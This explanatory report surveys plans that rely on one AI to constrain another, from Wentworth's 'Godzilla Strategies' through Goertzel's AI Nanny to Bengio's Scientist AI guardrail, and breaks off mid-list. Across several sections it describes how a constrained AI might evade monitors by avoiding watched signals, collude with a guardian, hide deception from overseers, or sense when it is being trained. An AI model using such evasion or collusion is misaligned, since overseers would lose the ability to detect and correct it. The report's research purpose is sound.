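# Godzilla strategies: can humans rely on AIs more powerful than themselves to constrain other AIs?

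## The proposal, the 2022 essay against it, and what the label covers

An AI system is aligned if its aims lead it to act as the people responsible for it intend, even when they cannot check what it does. Nobody has a reliable way to ensure this for systems more capable than their makers, and some researchers would give part of the work to AI. One AI would watch another, judge its answers, switch it off or even fight it. John Wentworth (2022), in *Godzilla Strategies*, compared such plans to asking one giant monster to protect Tokyo from a larger one. His essay started a long argument about whether an AI in this role makes people safer or only gives them a second AI to worry about. In this report, the *guardian* is the AI that watches, and the *constrained AI* is the one it must keep in check.

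### Why people might want an AI to do the checking

Developers choose a measure of success for a modern AI and let a training process adjust the numbers in a neural network until the network scores well, rather than writing out the AI's aims line by line. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two things that can then go wrong. Outer alignment is about whether people would like the result if the system did pursue what its developers rewarded. Inner alignment is about whether the trained system pursues that objective or something else that happened to earn the same score.

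If developers reward an agent for following human instructions, they may get one that simply follows instructions, or one that obeys because obedience is currently a good way to acquire resources. The two behave alike during training, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence about which one the developers have.

The evidence weakens further as systems become more capable. A system trained on human approval can learn to produce bad ideas that sound convincing. People will notice if those ideas fail quickly, but Hubinger notes that if failure takes years to show, the method can look better than it is in the meantime. He also doubts that people who look inside the network of a finished system would catch one that was actively trying to trick their tools.

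A guardian AI is appealing because it can read as fast as the constrained AI writes and can have expertise that the people in charge lack. It may not need to be more capable than the AI it constrains, since judging work is often easier than producing it. Hubinger asks of every safety method whether a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead, and whether the finished system would still do the jobs people want done. A method that needs a human expert to read everything will have trouble meeting either criterion.

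### The joke and the essay

The Godzilla comparison comes from *The Slow Winter* (Mickens, 2013), a comic essay about computer chips written for the computing association USENIX. Its main character, a chip designer named John, works with transistors so small that they switch at random, leak voltage and are disrupted by cosmic rays. He reads about a scheme in which software detects a faulty computation and runs it again. John reflects that software barely works on good hardware, so using it to repair bad hardware is like "asking Godzilla to prevent Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan". Mickens adds, "THIS DOES NOT LEAD TO RISING PROPERTY VALUES IN TOKYO," and advises chip designers to stop shrinking the transistors.

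This is wrong as engineering, because software works around hardware faults all the time. Mickens, whose own research included storage systems for data centres, was writing comedy. Several readers of *Godzilla Strategies* who build large computer systems pointed out the error, including a former Google engineer who reported that the company works around such faults at enormous scale.

Wentworth published his essay on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment. He quoted Mickens's passage and gave three examples of the same mistake in AI safety: using one AI to oversee another, having two AIs debate each other, and using one "maybe-somewhat-aligned" AI to help design the next. Researchers already knew some ways such plans could fail. One AI might end up much more powerful than the other. The two might strike an acausal agreement, in which each works out what the other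 would do and they cooperate without exchanging a message. Or they might settle into a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither gains by changing only its own behavior) that is bad for humans.

Wentworth thought lists like this were useful for technical research, but he worried that people who read a list of known failure modes would easily come to think that a whole plan would work if it dealt with every item.

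Wentworth counters that thought by asking the reader to imagine being the Mayor of Tokyo. Researchers bring the mayor a long, clever plan for having Godzilla fight Mega-Godzilla, with a safeguard against every problem the mayor can think of. Wentworth says the mayor obviously should not conclude that Tokyo will survive, even without being able to say what is wrong with the plan.

The mayor's reasoning can be written as a piece of probability. Let *p* be the chance, before any review, that the plan has a fatal flaw, and let *d* be the chance that a review finds the flaw if there is one. Assume that reviewers never raise a false alarm. After a review that finds nothing, the chance of a fatal flaw is

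$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, figures chosen only for illustration, a clean review lowers the risk from 90 per cent to about 82 per cent, and the mayor is right to refuse. With *d* = 0.95, the risk falls to 31 per cent. With *d* back at 0.5 and a starting risk of only 10 per cent, a clean review leaves a risk of about 5 per cent. The case for refusing therefore depends on a high starting estimate of danger, and it is much stronger if reviewers miss a lot. People disagree about whether either condition holds for an AI guardian, and a comparison with a film monster, for which everyone grants both, cannot settle that disagreement.

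Wentworth expects trouble because he thinks these plans are brittle, in that one unforeseen error causes a failure nobody can undo. He kept the essay short because he expected the real discussion to happen in the comments.

Commenters were divided. One thanked Wentworth for naming an intuition they had long had. Another strongly downvoted the post, saying it urged people to adopt the mayor's attitude without showing why they should, when many oversight methods are less fragile than a monster fight. A third compared Wentworth to someone who responds to each new safety feature on an aircraft by telling the designer that the plane could still crash. That objection applies to every possible plan, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The most useful defence came from a reader who narrowed the claim, arguing that people do build reliable things, including computers, from certain unreliable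 parts, but that the methods rest on assumptions that may not hold for advanced AI. The phrase still spread, and by the end of 2023 about thirty later posts and comments on LessWrong and the related Effective Altruism Forum had linked to the essay.

### What Wentworth said he meant

Read literally, the essay condemns any use of one AI to protect people from another. But when a reader asked whether he wanted to dismiss the whole category, Wentworth answered that he mostly objected to "one AI saving us from another as the primary mechanism of alignment", and gave most of the strategies in Hubinger's survey as examples.

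Another reader accused him of contradicting the essay by conceding that there might be less brittle ways to deal with Godzilla. He had written that things would look different if people knew Godzilla's internals and psychology in detail, including what sends him into a frenzy, what puts him to sleep, and when tests on small lizards carry over to him. He replied that the key distinction is between clever methods for controlling something people understand and clever methods for controlling something they don't. He said the essay had left this distinction out because it was short.

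Wentworth stated his view most carefully in reply to a reader who doubted that every such plan must be brittle. He wrote that Godzilla plans are brittle by default, and that a plan stops being brittle only if some part of it other than the guardian does the hard part of alignment. He thought one could then probably add a guardian and still have a viable plan.

From these remarks, a *Godzilla strategy* can be defined as a safety plan that relies mainly on one powerful, poorly understood AI to restrain another.

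The survey he named mostly fits, though less neatly than he implied. Hubinger describes eleven ways of building advanced AI safely, and in seven of them a model helps oversee or judge a model. One of the seven is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge so that each exposes the other's errors. The other six use what Hubinger calls amplification, in which a human answers questions while consulting a model *M*. Hubinger writes the pair as Amp(*M*). In the simplest version, developers train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), so that *M* learns to do alone what the human could do with its help. They then repeat this with the improved *M*. Each time the target of imitation changes, the human and the earlier model together inspect *M* for signs of deception or other catastrophic behaviour.

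In the remaining four proposals, people do the inspection, using tools for looking inside networks. Two of these also restrict what the AI is used for. In "microscope AI", developers train a system only to predict, then study what it has learned instead of letting it act. In "STEM AI", they confine a system to science, engineering and mathematics so that it never learns to model humans.

The label fits Hubinger's scheme imperfectly because Amp(*M*) includes a person. Elsewhere in the thread Wentworth exempts plans that keep a human in the loop, yet most of the plans he names as targets have one. The two positions are compatible if what matters is how much the human could notice without help. In Hubinger's scheme, the person uses the old model's help to look for deception in the new model, and has little else to go on if that help is bad. Hubinger also lets the model replace the human some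 of the time, for instance when it is confident. He concedes that a deceptive model might be able to hide from an overseer stronger than itself.

### Four tests

One commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* complained that the name is loaded language and asked whether people should refrain from summoning Batman because they might summon Godzilla by mistake. The commenter argued that nobody designs Godzilla or can reason about his decisions, whereas developers have a lot of influence over what a language model is and does. Someone else suggested that an AI of roughly human ability, if its makers had got its aims right, would be less like Godzilla than like a Jaeger, one of the giant robots that humans pilot against monsters in the film *Pacific Rim*.

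The complaint is fair. A name like this one settles by connotation what people ought to settle by argument. But the exchange in the comments also yields four questions that anyone can ask of a plan without first deciding whether its guardian is a monster:

1. Is the guardian beyond human checking? Wentworth's point about oversight is that people turn to AI because they cannot notice the relevant problems without it. If so, they may not notice the guardian's mistakes either.
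2. Does safety rest mainly on the guardian, or would other protections still hold if it failed?
3. How much can the guardian do? Here the idea comes from one of Wentworth's critics, who proposed a *shut-off guardian*, whose only possible output is a signal that switches the constrained AI off.
4. How well do people understand the guardian? Can they predict, from theory or long experience, how it will behave in conditions it has not met before?

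A plan is a Godzilla strategy when people cannot check or understand the guardian AI and depend on it for most of their safety. The range of actions the guardian can take mostly affects how much damage it could do if it goes wrong. "Powerful" in the definition refers mainly to ability, so an AI that can only write reports may still be too capable for its readers to check.

| Guardian | Beyond human checking? | Does safety rest mainly on it? | What can it do? | Well understood? | Godzilla strategy? |
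|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | No | Yes, for memory faults | Repair or report a flipped bit | Yes, mathematically | No |
| Watchdog chip | No | Seldom | Restart a processor | Yes | No |
| Weak AI watching a strong one | Partly | Depends on the plan | As little as one shut-off signal | Poorly | Only if little else protects people |
| AI research assistant | Not while a human can follow the work | No | Suggest | Poorly | Basically not |
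| AI that interprets another AI | Yes | Yes, if people have no other tools | Report | Poorly | Yes |
| Nanny AI | Yes | Yes | Almost anything | Disputed | Yes |

### The hard cases

Error-correcting memory was the readers' favourite counterexample. It stores extra check bits beside the data. Each check bit records whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones, and the groups overlap so that the pattern of failed checks identifies the position of a flipped bit. With *r* check bits there are 2^*r* possible patterns. Each data or check bit needs its own pattern, and so does the case with no error, so *n* bits of data require 2^*r* ≥ *n* + *r* + 1. Seven check bits are enough for 64 bits of data, and an eighth lets the memory detect two simultaneous flips but not repair them.

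Programmers rely on error-correcting code almost completely, since they write software as if memory never erred. Dependence on a safeguard is therefore not enough to make it a Godzilla strategy. Engineers know which errors the code will catch and which it may miss, such as three flips at once, and they can plan for those. Wentworth accepted the example on this basis, writing that he would be far more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another if alignment had a theory as solid as information theory.

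A watchdog is a small secondary processor that restarts the main one when the main one stops responding. One reader offered it as an everyday example of one computer overseeing another. The reader also described a variant in which a tiny microprocessor on the power line cuts the current if a complicated system starts to go wrong. A watchdog does only one thing, so engineers can test it thoroughly. But that also makes it of little use against misalignment, because a misaligned AI that responds promptly will never trigger it.

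If a small AI that reads a stronger AI's decisions replaces the watchdog's timer, much of that comfort is lost. The guardian's powers can stay as narrow as before, but its judgement now comes from training, and there is no theorem specifying what it will miss. People can test it on cases whose answers they know, but not on a strategy that only the stronger AI would think of. Whether the label applies then depends on the rest of the plan. The reader who proposed the shut-off guardian wanted it as one precaution among many, which puts it outside Wentworth's stated target. The same reader saw the danger that someone would overestimate the protection and take more risks elsewhere. A developer who did so and dropped the other precautions would have a Godzilla strategy, even if the guardian itself stayed the same.

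Wentworth considered using AIs as research assistants "basically not a Godzilla plan". He thought such a plan had problems of its own, but that the standard brittleness "doesn't really apply" with a human in the loop. He discussed the subject again in August 2022, in an off-the-cuff conversation summarized by Eli, a reader who disagreed with the essay. Wentworth agreed that weak AIs could help somewhat with alignment research, but questioned whether AIs weak enough not to be frightening could help enough.

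Eli thought it fairly likely that such AIs could supply at least half of the field's productivity. If AI contributes a share *s* of the output and human researchers produce as much as before, total output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so a half share doubles it. Wentworth replied that a doubling was very unlikely to decide the matter, because people would either solve alignment or miss by more than a factor of ten. For a tenfold increase, AI would have to contribute nine-tenths of the output, which Eli did not find crazy but gave less than even odds. That would be a problem for the exemption, which holds because a human can follow the work. It is much less clear that anyone still can when AI does nine-tenths of the research.

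Wentworth counted an AI trained to explain the inner workings of another AI as a Godzilla strategy, with one "magic black box" describing the inside of another. If the interpreter fails, he argued, nothing built into the plan will reveal it. Like an AI research assistant, the interpreter only writes reports, but its reports are harder to check. A researcher can run an experiment or read through a proof that an assistant suggests, whereas verifying a report on what a network is computing takes independent tools for reading networks, and the plan relies on the interpreter because people do not have good enough ones. Wentworth allowed that a guardian might have a decent chance of working if people had excellent tools of that kind, but the robustness would come from the tools.

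The "AI Nanny" is at the other extreme of power. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a system he called mildly superhuman, by which he meant perhaps "as far above humans as humans are above apes". It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a massive contingent of robots, and prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its task, including more capable AIs. It would constrain every rival that somebody might build, and the people who might build them, whereas the other guardians each watch a particular AI.

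Goertzel, who ran two AI companies, wanted more time before the Singularity, when machine intelligence would rapidly rise far above the human level. The nanny would keep the world stable for roughly 200 years and then hand control to a more intelligent AI. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly raising its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. The later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

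Goertzel's argument has five premises. First, halting technological progress is not feasible. Second, as technology advances, small groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, humans will become less and less able to monitor and prevent such dangers. Fourth, a nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology with a predictably high chance of producing a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel called the last premise a value judgement and the other four likely but uncertain. He disliked his conclusion and compared the nanny to government, which he also considered odious but necessary.

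Because everything would depend on such a system and nobody could check it once it was running, Goertzel's defence has to rest on understanding how it works. He expected the first advanced AIs to have explicit goals built into an architecture that drew on cognitive science, and he saw no reason why a system designed to pursue given goals would drift away from them. He granted that the problem might be more serious for a system that closely copied the brain and that its designers understood poorly. Today's leading AIs are trained neural networks. They do not closely copy the brain, but their designers understand them poorly enough that they are closer to that case than to the kind of system he expected.

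The sharpest objection is to Goertzel's fourth premise. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a Friendly AI, the fully trustworthy superhuman system for which the nanny was supposed to buy time. Goertzel had a partial answer. A Friendly AI must keep its goals intact while it rebuilds itself to be vastly more intelligent, and a nanny that hardly modifies itself avoids that difficulty. Its programmers would still have to state its goals correctly to begin with, which he called "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". The nanny would have instructions to consider that it might be misreading its goals, but he admitted that it might misread those instructions too. He also collected complaints about the idea,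 and replied only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

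## Does a guardian AI remove the alignment problem or move it?

Muehlhauser and Salamon objected to the AI Nanny that anyone able to make it safe would already have solved most of alignment. The same objection applies to guardians with much smaller jobs. In its general form it is the *displacement argument*, which holds that a guardian moves the alignment problem to the guardian and leaves it unsolved:

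1. People want a guardian because they cannot check the constrained AI themselves.
2. A guardian that can check it must be about as capable as the constrained AI at the relevant task.
3. People therefore cannot check the guardian either.
4. So their safety rests on the guardian's own alignment, which is the problem they started with.

Premise 4 is that safety now depends on the guardian's alignment and that aligning the guardian is as hard as the original problem. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that aligning the guardian is easier.

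### Yudkowsky's maxim and Wentworth's "hard part"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, put the argument as a maxim. He wrote that anyone who does not know how to reach a goal safely with one AI should not "imagine you can do it safely with 2 or more AIs". He added that a designer who understood the computations behind the right action would not need to picture them spread across several imaginary people. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, quotes the maxim and argues against it in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), an essay on the website Arbital.

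Yudkowsky's reasons go back to a May 2003 letter to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2004) posted it to a mailing list, in *Re: One or more AIs??*, after another member, Mark Waser, suggested that several friendly AIs could outvote one that had made a harmful change to itself. In the letter, Yudkowsky imagined a culture that sends urgent messages by runner. A runner stops if any of his organs fails, so the culture learns never to rely on a single runner. Then runners appear who can merge. A merged pair has two of every organ and stops only if both copies of the same organ fail.

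Suppose a runner has three vital organs, and each independently fails one time in ten. A single runner arrives about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If two run separately, at least one arrives about 93 per cent of the time. If they merge, so that the pair needs only one working organ of each kind, they arrive about 97 per cent of the time. The culture now loses more messages by following its old rule against trusting one runner than it would by sending the merged pair.

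The story shows that a single system can contain any redundancy a group offers, but it gives no reason to think people would find the single system easier to design or check. Waser thought an AI with enough internal partitions should count as several AIs anyway.

Yudkowsky's point about aims is a stronger objection to the idea of a guardian. He described two equally strong AIs, one that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples. They might avoid a damaging fight by splitting the solar system between them, including the resources that humans use. To the humans, the pair would look much like one AI that wanted both paperclips and staples. Humans have an evolved sense of fairness that can lead them to include bystanders in a truce, but an AI that only calculates its own gains would have no reason to do so. Somebody would have to build concern for humans into the AIs,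 and Yudkowsky thought this was "pretty much the same problem whether N=1000 or N=1", where N is the number of AIs.

Wentworth is more open to a guardian if some other part of the plan, such as excellent tools for reading networks, does "the hard part" of alignment. But he wrote in the comments on *Godzilla Strategies* that even then the guardian would add little and might do harm by making the machine-learning components more complex and brittle. To answer this version of the argument, the guardian's defenders must name what does the hard part in their plan.

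### Does the guardian need as much ability?

Premise 1 is true in two senses. A company may be unable to check an AI's output because there is too much of it to read, or because people would not understand it. If the only problem is volume, staff can read a random sample and estimate how often the guardian got it wrong. The displacement argument therefore holds only if people would not understand the output.

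Many engineers doubt Premise 2. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of a path-planning program. The planner may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but a second program can test the path against requirements that read almost like plain English. The reader connected this to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

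That comparison supports less than it seems to. In the class NP, a solution comes with short evidence that it is correct. For example, anyone can check a finished school timetable for clashes between lessons. But a plan is harmless only if none of its possible consequences is bad. Someone can disprove that by finding one bad consequence, but confirming it takes a proof that covers all of them. A weak checker is enough when designers can write down the requirements, as they can for a path that must avoid walls. They usually can't do that for a new drug or a financial strategy, so the checker needs much of the expertise that went into the plan.

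A limited guardian might look for warning signs instead. Another reader proposed some safeguards that search a growing network for parts that compute how quickly poisons kill people, when the system has no need to know this, and others that watch for unusual processor use. Such monitors can recognise a sign without understanding the plan behind it. They fail if the constrained AI can guess which signs people watch for and avoid them. The reader anticipated this and wanted further safeguards to detect the avoidance, but these would need to recognise the strategy of a more capable system. Premise 2 is therefore false for many ordinary tasks, but much harder to reject when the constrained AI is trying to get past the guardian.

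Premise 3 fails if people can check the guardian's answers one at a time, or can extend trust to it in small steps from AIs they already trust. If they can do neither, anyone defending the guardian has to dispute premise 4.

### Christiano's case for combining different objectives

Christiano takes Yudkowsky's "imaginary people" to describe any system whose parts are optimised for different objectives, with no explicit objective for the whole. He sees nothing wrong with such systems, partly because alignment research often works by reduction. Reducing problem A to problem B means showing how a solution to B could be used to solve A. Such a method often uses the solution to B several times, in different roles. If B is "train a model to score well on a given objective", the result will be a system with several optimised parts. He argues that anyone who objects to all such systems must either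 reject reductions or show that these designs cannot work.

Reducing problem A to problem B is useful only if B is easier than A, or at least better defined. Reducing the alignment of one highly capable agent to the alignment of another is logically valid but makes no progress. The displacement argument describes this case, and Christiano's defence of reductions does not by itself show that a proposed guardian avoids it.

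He also explains that developers do not train every part for what people really want, because nobody can give feedback on that in a form that a training process can use. The self-driving cars of 2015 had separately optimised parts for vision, control and route planning, and no one had a precise definition of good driving. When engineers use formal methods, they normally prove that a system has particular properties, such as never failing in a certain way, rather than that the whole system serves its user as well as possible.

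His main example of a property that belongs to the whole and to none of the parts is the generative adversarial network. It consists of two neural networks that developers train against each other, for instance to produce realistic pictures of faces. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. If real pictures *x* have distribution *p*, generated ones have distribution *q*, and *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate, the standard version of the game has the value

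$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise *V* and the generator to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is *D*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/(*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)).

A generator that imitates coin tosses is a simpler example than one that imitates faces. Suppose real tosses come up heads 70 per cent of the time and the generator starts at 50 per cent. The best discriminator then gives heads a probability of 0.7/1.2, or about 58 per cent, of being real, and gives tails 0.3/0.8, or about 38 per cent, so the generator gains by producing more heads. If it produces only heads, the discriminator gives heads 0.7/1.7, or about 41 per cent, and treats tails as certainly real, so the generator gains by producing more tails. The only equilibrium is a generator that produces 70 per cent heads, at which point the discriminator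 can do no better than answer 50 per cent every time.

The generator never receives a real toss as input, and neither network is rewarded for copying the distribution of real tosses. At equilibrium, the generator's output still matches that distribution exactly. In practice, training can circle the equilibrium or miss it.

The proof in this example assumes the best possible discriminator. With a weak one, the generator improves only until the discriminator can no longer distinguish its samples from the training data, which is close to how Christiano describes a real system. The discriminator also learns from real pictures, which in Wentworth's terms solve the hard part of the problem. A developer who trained a guardian against a constrained AI would need something similar, such as a collection of plans that people know to be safe. Premise 1 implies that people have no way to compile such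 a collection for the plans that matter most.

Christiano limits his defence to parts that developers optimise for an immediate result, such as a good answer to the current question. He agrees that combining agents with conflicting long-term goals will produce only some compromise between those goals, and gives the example of two agents who let each other steal cookies. He also accepts that training for an immediate result could produce a network with long-term goals of its own, if that were the simplest way to do the task. In 2015 he saw little reason to expect this, but he thought that if it did happen, people would probably be unable to control what such systems valued.

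He and Yudkowsky thus agree about guardians that are agents with long-term goals, but disagree about whether a system without such goals can be capable enough.

### Scientist AI: prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to build a guardian that has no goals. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) proposes that a system should reject an action if its probability of causing harm might be too high. The system would estimate that probability using a set of theories, weighted by how well they fit the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, develops this into a design called Scientist AI and suggests using it to help build more capable AIs safely. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

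The guardrail is based on the idea that preventing a bad action only requires predicting that the action is likely to cause harm. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio described a predictor of this kind, which, like a weather model, has no stake in the outcome it predicts.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the fullest technical account. Their predictor *Q* takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true. Designers specify a harmful event *H*, for example that an AI has copied itself to an outside server. Ordinary program code then asks the predictor how likely *H* is if the system takes a proposed action *a*, and how likely it is if the system does nothing. In the context *c*, the code blocks the action when

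$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\mathrm{do}(a))-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\mathrm{do}(\text{nothing}))\ \ge\ \alpha$$

Here logit *p* is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *α* is a threshold the designers choose. The "do" means the predictor must estimate what the action would cause. Bengio and colleagues state the rule for releasing an answer, which they treat as one kind of action.

If *α* = 1, the code blocks an action that raises the risk of *H* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because that adds 2.3 to the log-odds. It allows an action that raises the risk from 20 to 21 per cent, which adds only 0.06 to the log-odds but about eleven times as much risk in absolute terms. Small increases can also accumulate without any single action triggering the block. If a hundred actions each added 0.05 to the log-odds and the increases simply summed, the risk would grow from 1 in 10,000 to about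 1.5 per cent.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the deployment as a whole. They acknowledge that designers must check, or assume, that the rule for single actions keeps the total below that limit. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Where it isn't, as with a system flying an aircraft, designers would need another cautious default.

The guardian still needs just as much ability, because a predictor cannot foresee the harm in a plan it does not understand. According to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*, LawZero's ultimate aim is guardrails at least as intelligent and capable as the frontier models they monitor. LawZero thus accepts premise 2, and its case depends on premise 4.

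### How developers would train it

Current language models first learn to continue text people wrote, and then to give answers people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues think that imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards for approval teach a model to influence its audience. They would therefore change both stages of training.

Their predictor would learn from records that separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs would enter the data as facts. Almost everything else would enter as a record that somebody said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become a record that the society said so in 2025. The predictor must then explain why the society said it, and the explanations it considers must include that the claim is true. A single fact can explain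 what many people say in many places, so Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor's explanations to rely mostly on facts. Users could then ask whether a plan is dangerous, rather than what a person would say about it.

Training would push *Q* towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad prior over causal models of the world that favours short descriptions, and updating it on the data. No computer can calculate this posterior exactly. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, like the lines of a proof sketch. The predictor would assign each statement a probability, and the system would average over them. People could read the statements to see what an answer depended on.

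The other change restricts what training may reward. Under what Bengio and colleagues call *consequence-invariant* training, developers never favour one version of the predictor over another because of the effects its answers have on the world. This excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results, and even choosing between saved versions by how they performed after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

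Training might nevertheless produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Here "dangerous" means that the predictor would push the risk of *H* above the limit for the whole deployment even with the guardrail in place. The central theorem bounds the chance of this at any step of training:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\cdot R$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two quantities by sorting predictors into bands of similar overall error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The proof is a few lines of averaging over the bands, so the bound is only as good as the argument that *C* and *R* are small.

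Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, and harming each user takes 100 messages that the predictor wrongly approves. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They warn that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a single hidden rule, such as "rate this chatbot's messages as safe", would produce all 10,000 errors.

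Bengio and colleagues rely on *C* to deal with such rules. They argue that training never rewards consequences, so it does not particularly favor finding one. But nobody can yet compute *R* or *C*. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a trillion instead, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments could refute the claim that *R* is small but could not establish it on their own.

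### What critics say

The main concerns in the post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* are that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent and that the method would fall short in both theory and practice. The post also expresses doubt that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. In the 2026 design, the predictor does forecast the effects of its own answers. This creates a problem when several different forecasts would each come true if issued. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure, while a forecast that it will survive may save it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the surrounding code, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit.

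The harder problem is getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. Parts of the network might hold information that never appears in the Explainer's output, and a hidden process in those parts could in principle steer the answers about safety. Bengio's team expects such steering either to appear in the explanations or to cause a pattern of errors that training penalises.

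Somebody must also define *H*. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question that they do not resolve, and they remark that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", which is close to Wentworth's view. They argue that *H* need not be perfect, because it affects only what the guardrail blocks and training never rewards the predictor for bringing *H* about or preventing it.

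This is a good answer as far as the predictor is concerned, but the constrained AI may still gain a great deal from a harmful plan that the definition misses. If its developers keep training it with the guardrail on, they may teach it to find such plans. The theorem does not cover questions that an adversary has designed to mislead the predictor, and a guardian that watches a misaligned AI will probably face such questions.

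A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Bengio told Wiblin that developers could do this by asking the predictor which action would probably achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar guarantees can hold for such an agent and is working on the mathematics. But someone else could leave the safety goal out of the question. Bengio acknowledges that his guarantees do not stop people from misusing the system or removing the guardrail.

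Other critics think Scientist AI will arrive too late. When Wiblin interviewed Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and a frontier-scale model would cost billions. Wiblin asked why the leading companies were not investing in the method if, as Bengio believes, it might produce more capable systems. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current methods and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

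### What LawZero had shown by late 2026

The mathematics appeared in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million, which would help considerably with larger experiments but is still far less than billions. Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?* still describes the system as one that researchers are building.

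The one experiment in *Research*, LawZero's list of its work, tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either blanking out some of the activity or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers have used the blanking method during training, the researchers suggest that a model might sense when it is being trained. The result gives some support to LawZero's worries about current models, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

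LawZero lists no working guardrail and no comparison between its kind of predictor and an ordinary model. Bengio and colleagues state what a method for separating facts from claims in the training data must achieve, but they don't supply a finished method. Their theory also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch, whereas LawZero planned to start with existing open models. Experiments on those models could show whether the new training makes a model more honest, but a good result would not show that the theorem's conditions hold.

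### When moving the problem also shrinks it

A guardian makes the alignment problem smaller if the remaining problems are, taken together, easier than aligning the constrained AI directly. This requires evidence about the guardian that people lack about the constrained AI. A training process that never rewards the guardian for the consequences of its actions could provide some, if developers could show that they had followed it and that it worked. A second copy of the constrained AI, instructed to watch the first, provides almost none, because both copies would share any hidden aim that training produced.

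The guardian's job must also require less understanding of human values than the constrained AI's job does. The guardian's judgement becomes simpler if people can settle for a rough definition of harm and accept that it will block some harmless actions. They also need a safe default for when it does. Restricting the guardian's output to a single shut-off signal does not make deciding when to send it any simpler.

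A narrow guardian must still be capable enough to recognise the harm it is meant to stop. Goertzel's nanny was very capable, but its job was so large that it would be hard to specify. A watchdog chip has a job that is easier to specify but lacks the nanny's ability to recognise harm. Scientist AI is an attempt to combine the nanny's understanding with a role closer to the watchdog's.

Even if a guardian AI that filters plans worked as designed, people would still have to define harm, and they would make mistakes. But a mistake in a filter is less dangerous than the same mistake in an agent's goal, because the filter only lets through harmful plans that the definition misses, while an agent with a flawed goal may search for them. This advantage shrinks if the constrained AI searches for such plans itself, so the guardian must also withstand deliberate attempts to find its errors.

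## Does adding an AI safeguard lower the risk?

A guardian is worth having if it leaves people safer than they would be without it, even if it isn't perfectly aligned. Readers of *Godzilla Strategies* spent much of their thread arguing over whether a guardian would do so, and simple arithmetic settles some of their disagreement.

### Why Wentworth calls these plans brittle

Wentworth's argument has four steps:

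1. No complicated plan goes exactly as its designers expect, and a plan that sets powerful AIs against each other will meet problems nobody foresaw.
2. People bring in a guardian because they cannot notice the relevant problems themselves.
3. If an unforeseen problem affects the guardian, they will therefore not notice that either.
4. Nobody can correct an error that nobody notices, so it continues until it causes a disaster.

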